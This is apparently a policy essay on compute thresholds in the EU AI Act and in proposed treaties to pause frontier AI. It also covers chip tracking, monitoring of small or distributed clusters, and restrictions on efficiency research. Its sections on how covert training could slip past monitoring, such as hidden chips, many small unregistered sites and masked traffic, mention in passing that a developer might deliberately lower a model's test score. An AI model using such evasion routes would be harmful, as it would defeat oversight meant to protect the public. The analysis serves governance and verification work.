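Compute thresholds stay fixed while the capability a given amount of compute can produce keeps rising. Grok 4's training used about 50 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about as well with less than half the threshold. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but officials would first have to notice it.

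At the same time, more models are crossing the thresholds because companies keep making their training runs larger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more developers over time while missing models as capable as those it once covered.

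Most of the political pressure is to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for this to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold alone through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

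Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is meant to catch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that regulators were supposed to raise the 10²⁶ figure over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems. To do that, they would have to raise it about fivefold a year, the rate at which the largest training runs have grown. A threshold meant to catch a fixed dangerous ability would have to fall as fast as the compute requirement does. If the two thresholds started at the same figure and the requirement fell tenfold a year, they would differ by a factor of more than 100,000 after three years. A rising threshold can be defended for cyber attacks, but a falling one makes more sense for biological weapons.

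If compute thresholds were lowered to match falling requirements, they would soon cover ordinary work. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million. If a threshold set there fell tenfold each year, after three years it would cover runs costing about $70,000, which many university groups can afford. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that the compute needed for harmful campaigns overlaps with what common academic and business projects use. The compute for a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Lowering thresholds far enough to stop such campaigns would therefore disrupt much harmless work.

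### The figures in proposed treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them, all from 2025, set compute limits: one by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Most forbid training above one limit and require a licence or monitoring above a lower one. Three also require owners of clusters above a set size to get a licence or accept monitoring.

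The last column of the table is my calculation of how much computation the largest cluster below that size could do in 90 days, at 40% of its peak speed.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above | Clusters licensed or monitored above | Largest exempt cluster, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | 4.9×10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | – |
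| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 3.1×10²³ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) | 3.1×10²⁴ FLOP |

The strict limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The 10²⁷ FLOP limit would have let licensed developers carry out every training run with a public compute estimate, including Grok 4's, while the 10²⁴ limit would have forbidden the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

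Miotti would also forbid clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would forbid those faster than 10²⁰, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, Miotti's largest legal cluster would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice his cap on speed is much tighter than his cap on training compute. Aguirre's largest legal cluster could perform the same computation in under ten months.

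The two lower limits in the MIRI proposal don't quite fit together. The parties would have to monitor any run above 10²² FLOP, but a cluster of sixteen H100s would be exempt from monitoring and could perform that much computation in 18 days. Even before methods improve, such a cluster could complete a run of up to about 5×10²² FLOP unmonitored in about three months.

### Dangerous models below the line, and on clusters nobody watches

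*The Closing Window* describes a treaty modelled on the MIRI proposal. Its threshold works only while models trained below it are harmless and training a more advanced model takes a cluster large enough to be monitored. Better methods weaken both conditions, but the two problems need different remedies.

If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls below the treaty's threshold, inspectors at a registered data centre would have no grounds to stop the training, so the parties would have to lower the threshold. Under the MIRI proposal, inspectors would at least know about registered runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give the parties some warning and some room to tighten the limit. If the compute needed started at 10²⁴ FLOP, it would reach 10²² after two years if it fell tenfold a year, or after a little over four years if it fell threefold a year.

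The parties would also have to agree on each new threshold. If they waited for proof that the current one was too high, that proof might come only after someone had trained a dangerous model below it.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help when training happens on a cluster nobody monitors, because the run would already be illegal and the parties wouldn't know about it. They would have to find or register smaller clusters, or slow the fall in the compute that dangerous capabilities require. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Enforcing the rule against large unregistered clusters therefore depends heavily on tracing chips before anyone can hide them.

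If the compute requirement keeps falling, hardware that these schemes deliberately exclude will eventually meet it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed limiting controls to specialised AI chips, partly to protect ordinary consumers, but warned that progress in hardware and software would weaken many such controls over time. Koopmanschap and Barten also excluded gaming cards from their analysis.

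Either failure would be hard to undo. The treaty in *The Closing Window* would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No known method can prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model exists, the parties would have to monitor the use of models as well as training, even on very small clusters. *The Closing Window* therefore classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and advances in training across many small clusters as difficult to reverse.

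### How long a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would last

Suppose negotiators adopt the MIRI figures, and that today any model trained with less than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit is harmless but one trained with slightly more might not be. Sixteen H100s running for 90 days supply about 4.9×10²² FLOP, so the compute requirement has to fall about 20-fold before they can train a model as capable as one trained at the limit today. That takes 2.7 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, 1.3 years if it falls tenfold and 0.7 years if it falls 60-fold.

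A group willing to train for longer needs a smaller fall. The table shows how many years it would have to wait before starting.

| Length of run | Compute supplied | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.9×10²² FLOP | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 180 days | 9.8×10²² FLOP | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 year | 2.0×10²³ FLOP | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 years | 4.0×10²³ FLOP | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

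If compute requirements fall threefold a year, the one-year run would finish after about 2.5 years and the 90-day run after about 3.0. If they fall tenfold a year, the one-year run would finish after about 1.7 years and the 90-day run after about 1.6. If they fall 60-fold a year, the 90-day run would finish after about one year. A long run also gives the authorities more time to find the cluster.

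So an exempt cluster could train a model of the forbidden kind after one to two and a half years. It could take longer, since the small experiments with public data and methods found gains of only 1.6- to 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the 90-day run would be enough only after 3.3 to 6.4 years. Restricting efficiency research under the treaty might also slow progress. But a group that could start from a strong open-weight model would need less compute than the example assumes, and if several exempt clusters could train one model together, each would do only part of the work.

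Negotiators could gain time by setting the limit below the level at which they think danger begins. A tenfold margin adds 2.1 years if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold and seven months if it falls 60-fold. The proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP seem to allow more time, because their exempt clusters fall much further short of the limit. If danger began exactly at 10²⁷ and the requirement fell tenfold a year, it would take 3.5 years to come within reach of the largest exempt cluster in Miotti's proposal, and 2.5 years in Aguirre's. But if danger begins at 10²⁶, both proposals would already allow anyone with a licence to carry out a dangerous run.

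### What training totals leave out

These thresholds count operations during training, but a developer can raise a model's ability afterwards by using more compute at inference. The model can reason for longer before it answers, produce many attempts and choose among them, or work through a problem with tools and a record of earlier steps. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU Act's threshold nor the revoked American one attached any duty to inference compute. Two developers could therefore report the same training compute for models that differ greatly in ability once deployed.

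The gap matters less if a dangerous capability requires a great deal of inference compute. *The Closing Window* notes that using it may then be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. If a small cluster is enough, a limit on training compute misses part of the risk.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can also add capability with little compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes about 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommend counting only pre-training compute toward a threshold, because many developers may fine-tune the same model, and measuring every version again would burden all of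 them for a small change in the total.

That advice is now dated. DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3, a larger share than any Heim and Koessler had listed. The AI Act's preamble, by contrast, counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. But R1 falls well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold whether or not that compute is included.

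Treaty drafters have proposed separate rules for fine-tuning. The MIRI proposal forbids post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, a limit that R1's would have exceeded about sevenfold. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's abilities, however much compute it uses. This fits the risk better, but inspectors would have to judge what the training did to the model as well as how much compute it used. Distillation raises a similar problem.

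### Whether a fixed number can work

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments should not rely on compute thresholds, partly because developers can improve models at inference time. In passages quoted in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If the relationship keeps changing, a threshold that separates risky models from harmless ones this year may not do so next year, and lawmakers may not notice.

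Heim and Koessler also call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Training compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its abilities, and abilities predict risk, but each link is imperfect. Unlike Hooker, they conclude that regulators should use a threshold as an initial filter to choose which models to examine, then base the required safeguards on tests of the models themselves. A regulator could also impose precautions when a model crosses the threshold and lift them if tests show that they are unnecessary.

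Other regulators already use crude filters in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although the number of users is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is.

Heim and Koessler also argue that no better filter exists. Companies know their training compute in advance, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing their data or code. A company can't use less compute without getting a weaker model, but it might be able to deliberately lower the model's score on a particular test. Heim and Koessler expect better methods to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk, and want regulators to revise the threshold as that happens.

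I think defenders of compute thresholds have the stronger case when laws target the leading companies. The companies with the most compute still tend to reach new abilities first, so regulators can use a threshold near the frontier to identify which companies to watch and to gain time to prepare before others catch up. Belfield, who supports this kind of regulation, concedes that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or companies learned to spread training across many sites.

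Heim and Koessler's answer to Hooker depends on regular updates to thresholds, and lawmakers have so far had little practice at making them. The EU's threshold dates from 2023 and was still 10²⁵ FLOP in September 2026, although the Commission can change it without new primary legislation. Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic updates. One group of researchers he cites recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The American order was revoked before anyone had revised its threshold.

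Automatic adjustment would avoid the delay, but the regulator would have to choose a rate in advance. If the regulator lowered the threshold threefold a year to keep covering the same ability, but the compute required for that ability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If the threshold fell tenfold a year and the requirement threefold, the threshold would be 37 times too low and would cover many harmless projects. Heim and Koessler discuss setting thresholds in effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, but they consider it much harder to measure.

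Hooker's objection is more serious for treaties. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. The MIRI proposal uses compute alone to impose the strictest possible requirement, a ban, at a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its supporters argue that testing a model after training is too late if nobody can reliably delete a dangerous one, so they accept a ban that stops many harmless models. But as methods improve, the same threshold would begin to allow dangerous models, and the parties might have only a year or two to notice.

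## Ways to keep detection working as requirements fall

Governments could respond to falling compute requirements by monitoring smaller clusters, restricting research that makes training more efficient, monitoring something other than training, or accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and preparing for them. Monitoring smaller clusters extends detection by only a few years, because the clusters needed to train dangerous models soon shrink to the size of ordinary computers. Restricting research could delay this much longer, but only if it stopped nearly all progress, and AI systems that do research would make the restrictions less effective. Defences that don't depend on who trained the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could keep working as requirements fall, but they don't exist for every danger.

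### A treaty built around sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty that would bar anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would limit any training run to 10²⁴ FLOP and any unmonitored cluster to 16 H100s. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its Executive Council.

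The coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist. Its intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, mandatory declarations, electricity data, inspections and whistleblower reports. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them at a monitored site. New chips are easier to follow because so few factories make them, and inspectors could trace each one from production to installation.

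Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips at monitored sites. They would mainly need to distinguish training from inference, since people could keep using existing models. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only approved methods. States outside the agreement would face export controls, then sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition might disrupt their projects.

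In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. They also expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect, so a model trained at the limit would by then be better than one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today.

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher plan that would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A state that left such a treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas a state that left the draft treaty could start training on the chips it already had. The draft keeps the chips so that people can still use today's AI. Falling compute requirements make that choice riskier every year, because a state that broke out would need fewer chips and less time.

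### Extending the watch to small owners

Monitoring gives the same assurance as before only if the size of the smallest monitored cluster falls as fast as the compute requirement. The table starts from the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. Its slowest rate of decline, 1.7-fold a year, is close to what analysts have found since 2019 for the compute needed to match GPT-2.

| Years after the start | 1.7× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
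|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 H100s | 5.3 H100s | 1.6 H100s |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |

A top gaming card does about 0.4 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. The limit would fall to that level after about 7 years at the slowest rate, 3.4 years at threefold a year and 1.6 years at tenfold a year. Well before then, it would cover many university departments and small companies, since five H100s cost roughly $160,000. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

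Monitoring also costs more as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. In the same source, the estimate for data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, is 10,000 to 30,000. Sixteen H100s draw less than a quarter of 0.1 megawatts.

A lower limit means more work for inspectors but no new technical problem with chips they already know about, because they can watch each chip separately. Hidden chips become harder to find. Ten thousand H100s produce so much heat that they usually need a row of cooling towers, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A thousand can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in an ordinary-looking shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched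 satellite images for data centres and found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four below that size.

Sales records are more helpful. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of sixteen chips, though nobody knows how many of the missing chips are deliberately hidden.

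If governments track all new chips, they only have to search for hidden ones once, when the treaty starts. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett therefore wants them to begin tracking now, before smuggling and ordinary sales scatter more chips. He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power from cloud companies instead.

For billing, cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. He also cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work. A customer could also divide a job between several providers.

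Counters built into the chips would be harder to avoid. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Over those five and a half to eight years, a compute requirement falling threefold a year would drop by a factor of 400 to 6,500. Unless algorithmic progress was much slower, gaming cards would be powerful enough to matter before the counters arrived. Other monitoring infers from outside what chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026) warns that better algorithms will make this monitoring easier to evade deliberately, so MIRI recommends starting research on secure chips early.

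### Training spread over many sites

A covert project might also link many small clusters, none of which has to register. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training that one developer spreads over several clusters from training in which a community contributes its own machines. They warn that policymakers often confuse the two. A regulator might find one company behind the first kind, but the second may have no single organisation to inspect.

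The draft treaty forbids both above its limits. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips work together on a task. But an inspector who finds one small site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger network.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a MIRI researcher's simulations of such networks, which showed that the original definition was too permissive. MIRI responded by adding a memory limit, so that a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, would have to register even if its chips were slow enough to stay under the computing limit. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

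More sites give investigators more chances to find a network, because every site needs equipment, electricity and visits from technicians. MIRI expects a network of this kind to need tens of thousands of sites, so one worried technician or one surprise inspection could reveal it. Traffic from one site might lead inspectors to others, though the operator could try to mask it. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but he expects skilled operators to be able to hide from them too.

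MIRI's *Summary: TGT's 2026 ICML Papers* (2026) reports an estimate that small unregistered sites could together exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware. At that price, only governments and very large companies are plausible suspects. If the compute requirement fell tenfold a year and the hardware cost fell in proportion, an equally capable model would need less than $40 million of hardware after two years. The network would have hundreds of sites instead of tens of thousands, leaving investigators far fewer witnesses and purchases to find.

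Better methods also weaken the memory limit by reducing the number of parameters a model needs for a given ability. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters. If later methods get the same ability from 11 billion parameters, training takes about 176 gigabytes, well under the limit. The memory rule is an easy improvement to the treaty, but it protects best against models as large as today's.

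### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI models more capable or undermines monitoring. Without restrictions, they argue, compute requirements would steadily fall until people could develop dangerous AI on consumer computers. Some improvements also arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. A completely different way of building AI might need so much less compute than current methods that a treaty based on chips would fail.

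The restrictions would have to be very effective. Suppose danger begins at exactly 10²⁴ FLOP and a group trains on sixteen unmonitored H100s for 90 days. The treaty would hold for 20 years only if the compute requirement fell no faster than 1.16-fold a year, or 1.08-fold if the group could train for a whole year. The slowest measurements of recent progress, from small experiments with public methods, are around 1.6-fold a year.

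Limits on chips might by themselves slow research, because experiments need compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. The table converts five of his estimates into H100s and adds the time sixteen H100s would take at 40% of peak speed.

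| Innovation | Compute used | Speed of the hardware | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9×10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.02 H100s | 24 minutes |
| Transformer | 4×10¹⁹ | 0.09 | under 2 hours |
| RMSNorm, a way to rescale numbers between layers | 1.4×10²⁰ | 0.15 | 6 hours |
| FlashAttention, faster arithmetic for transformers | 6.2×10²⁰ | 2.6 | 27 hours |
| ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 51 | – |

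Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. Capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of them. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed about the same share. The draft treaty leaves clusters of sixteen unmonitored, so its chip limit would have blocked fewer innovations. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow progress dramatically and that governments would need legal restrictions as well.

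The study counts all innovations equally, and the transformer, perhaps the most valuable on the list, needed less computing speed than a single H100 provides. Other omissions make caps look weaker than they are, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and a method that works in a small model may need much larger runs before anyone can trust it.

The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continued to 2028, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and the treaty's limits would restrict a typical project. But researchers under a cap would stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas they could test with little compute. Barnett thinks they might even concentrate on methods that help small systems most, which would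 work against the treaty's purpose.

### Checking that nobody does the research

A state can ban its companies from publishing or funding such research, but other states need evidence that the research has stopped. Scher and colleagues think this can be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs don't contain unfamiliar methods.

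MIRI's summary of its 2026 papers describes a study by Scher of more than 20 ways to verify such restrictions, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. Software could review a company's code first, so human inspectors would see it only if something looked wrong. The summary highlights whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it needs no new technology.

States with classified programmes are the hardest to check. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its secret laboratories too, and it would have trouble proving that it had none. Researchers could also move to countries that don't cooperate. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the small number of top researchers helps with detection, since rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into government work.

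Small groups depend much more than states do on what others publish. A ban that only ended open publication would leave them with the methods and data already public, plus whatever they found themselves. That could slow them a good deal even if some states cheated, provided those states' discoveries didn't leak.

The ban's effect would depend heavily on whether it covered data. If much of the progress comes from better training text, a ban on new algorithms would leave that source of progress open. Research on better training data is also hard to distinguish from ordinary work on cleaning and selecting text. The MIRI study deals mainly with algorithms and only partly with data.

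AI systems that do research would undermine any scheme based on interviewing people, because there would be no scientist to question. Running such a system may also take fewer chips than training a frontier model. Inspectors would have to monitor what people use AI for, which is much more intrusive than monitoring training. Scher and colleagues therefore want their treaty in force before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research.

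### Watching developers, models or their use

Governments can also monitor developers directly. Barnett recommends that they require companies to report their models' abilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips. He also mentions outside audits, interviews and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Falling compute requirements don't weaken these measures for companies that regulators already know about. But they let more groups build a given model, and a regulator can't inspect a group it has never heard of. Reporting rules should continue to show what the leading companies can do, but cover a smaller share of capable developers every year.

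Tests of finished models measure ability directly, so they don't go out of date as training takes less compute. Rival states would also need to prove to each other that the tested model is the one in use. MIRI's summary on verification suggests running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can prove which code it ran. The other state could then confirm that the tested parameters matched those in the deployed model. But tests come after training and cover only the models that developers submit.

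Regulators could also monitor inference. Ansari assessed 20 ways to observe, verify or restrict the use of models and found that 15 could build on technology that commercial providers already use. They suit cases where the provider cooperates and users have limited skill. He rated none of them adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the restrictions built into it, leaving only those that the provider's platform imposes.

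MIRI's researchers have studied how to audit a data centre whose owner isn't trusted. In one paper, they propose putting a device on every cable into the building to keep an encrypted record of all data passing through. Auditors could later ask the owner to resend some of the data and compare it with the record. In another paper, they show that an auditor who knows the exact hardware and software settings can rerun a model's work and get identical results, which leaves the owner less room to hide forbidden computation in small differences between results.

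These tools help only at sites that inspectors know about. A single gaming card, which nobody monitors, can already run fairly strong models. Inference monitoring would therefore stay useful longest against dangers that require a lot of inference, such as a very large number of hacking agents working at once.

### Using the leaders' head start

Pilz, Heim and Brown assume that dangerous abilities will spread and look for ways to use the time before they do. Large companies usually reach a new ability first, so governments can require them to test each model for harmful abilities and share the results. Before other developers catch up, officials can tighten controls on the other things an attacker needs, or pay companies to build defensive tools with their stronger models. In the meantime, Pilz and colleagues recommend that cloud companies verify who their customers are and learn to shut down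 harmful models quickly.

Some of these defences don't depend on how much compute was used to train a model. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer got help from a billion-dollar model or one trained at home. Better AI could still help attackers get around the screening, so the rules would need updating, but falling training costs alone wouldn't defeat them. Lower training costs alone also wouldn't let attackers exploit a software flaw once users have installed the fix.

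The time defenders have depends largely on whether developers release model weights, because open models trail the best closed ones by months, while it takes years before a small cluster can train a comparable model. A few months may be enough to repair widely used software, but not to change how laboratories around the world buy DNA.

Pilz and colleagues want companies to give vetted researchers controlled access to dangerous models instead of publishing the parameters. This could give defenders years of warning instead of months, at least against groups that can't steal the model or train their own. Defenders would still have less time against a rival state, which can train models much closer to the frontier. The restrictions would also make work harder for outside researchers and small companies that use open models.

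Scher and colleagues don't think defence is enough. Some attacks may stay much easier than the defence against them, with biological weapons as their main example, and even fields that eventually favour defenders may have a dangerous period before the defences are ready. Pilz and colleagues accept much of this and want governments to prepare ways to restrict abilities that strongly favour attackers, or models that nobody can control. They also warn that a voluntary pause by a few leading companies would gradually fail because more groups would become able to train such models.

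The two sides disagree mainly about how many dangers are of this kind and whether anyone will recognise them in time. If biology is the main exception, governments can protect a few physical supplies and tolerate the spread of most other abilities. If uncontrollable AI is a real possibility within a few years, the head start is useful mainly for agreeing on limits.

### Objections to wide monitoring

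Monitoring how people use AI raises serious privacy concerns, while inspecting a few hundred data centres raises only modest ones. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't. Engineers have tried to protect privacy by limiting what inspectors see. MIRI's researchers, for example, built software that recognises training from a chip's power and memory use without reading the data on it. Such methods could protect a data centre's customers, but they would do little for someone whose home computer is being monitored. Scher and colleagues use that prospect to defend research restrictions, which would burden some thousands of specialists so that governments never have to monitor everyone's computer.

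Restricting research would still be a heavy burden. Scher and colleagues agree that it is normally a bad idea, and they promise exceptions for safe, specific uses such as self-driving cars. They cite existing limits on nuclear and chemical research as precedents. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes training cheaper helps people who build medical tools as much as people who build weapons. Barnett accepts that slower progress would delay benefits, but thinks some delay is worth it.

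The draft treaty would also burden small developers. It lets anyone train with up to 10²² FLOP, about five times what GPT-2 took, without permission. Above that, small developers could use only approved methods, even though new methods are one of the few ways they can compete with rich companies. Renting chips would save them the cost of buying hardware but make them dependent on cloud companies, some of which sell competing models.

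The treaty would also concentrate power over AI in a council led by two governments, with authority to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up in charge of it. They propose multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency to prevent abuse. Their comparison will mostly persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon, because those who doubt it would be weighing the new surveillance powers against a much smaller danger.

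Falling requirements make this objection stronger. Each time the coalition lowered the limits to keep up, it would gain authority over more people, and the people it added would be less likely to be doing anything dangerous. The treaty could set a minimum cluster size that the council may not lower by itself. That would reassure small owners, but the treaty would stop protecting against dangerous models once they could be trained on clusters too small to be monitored.
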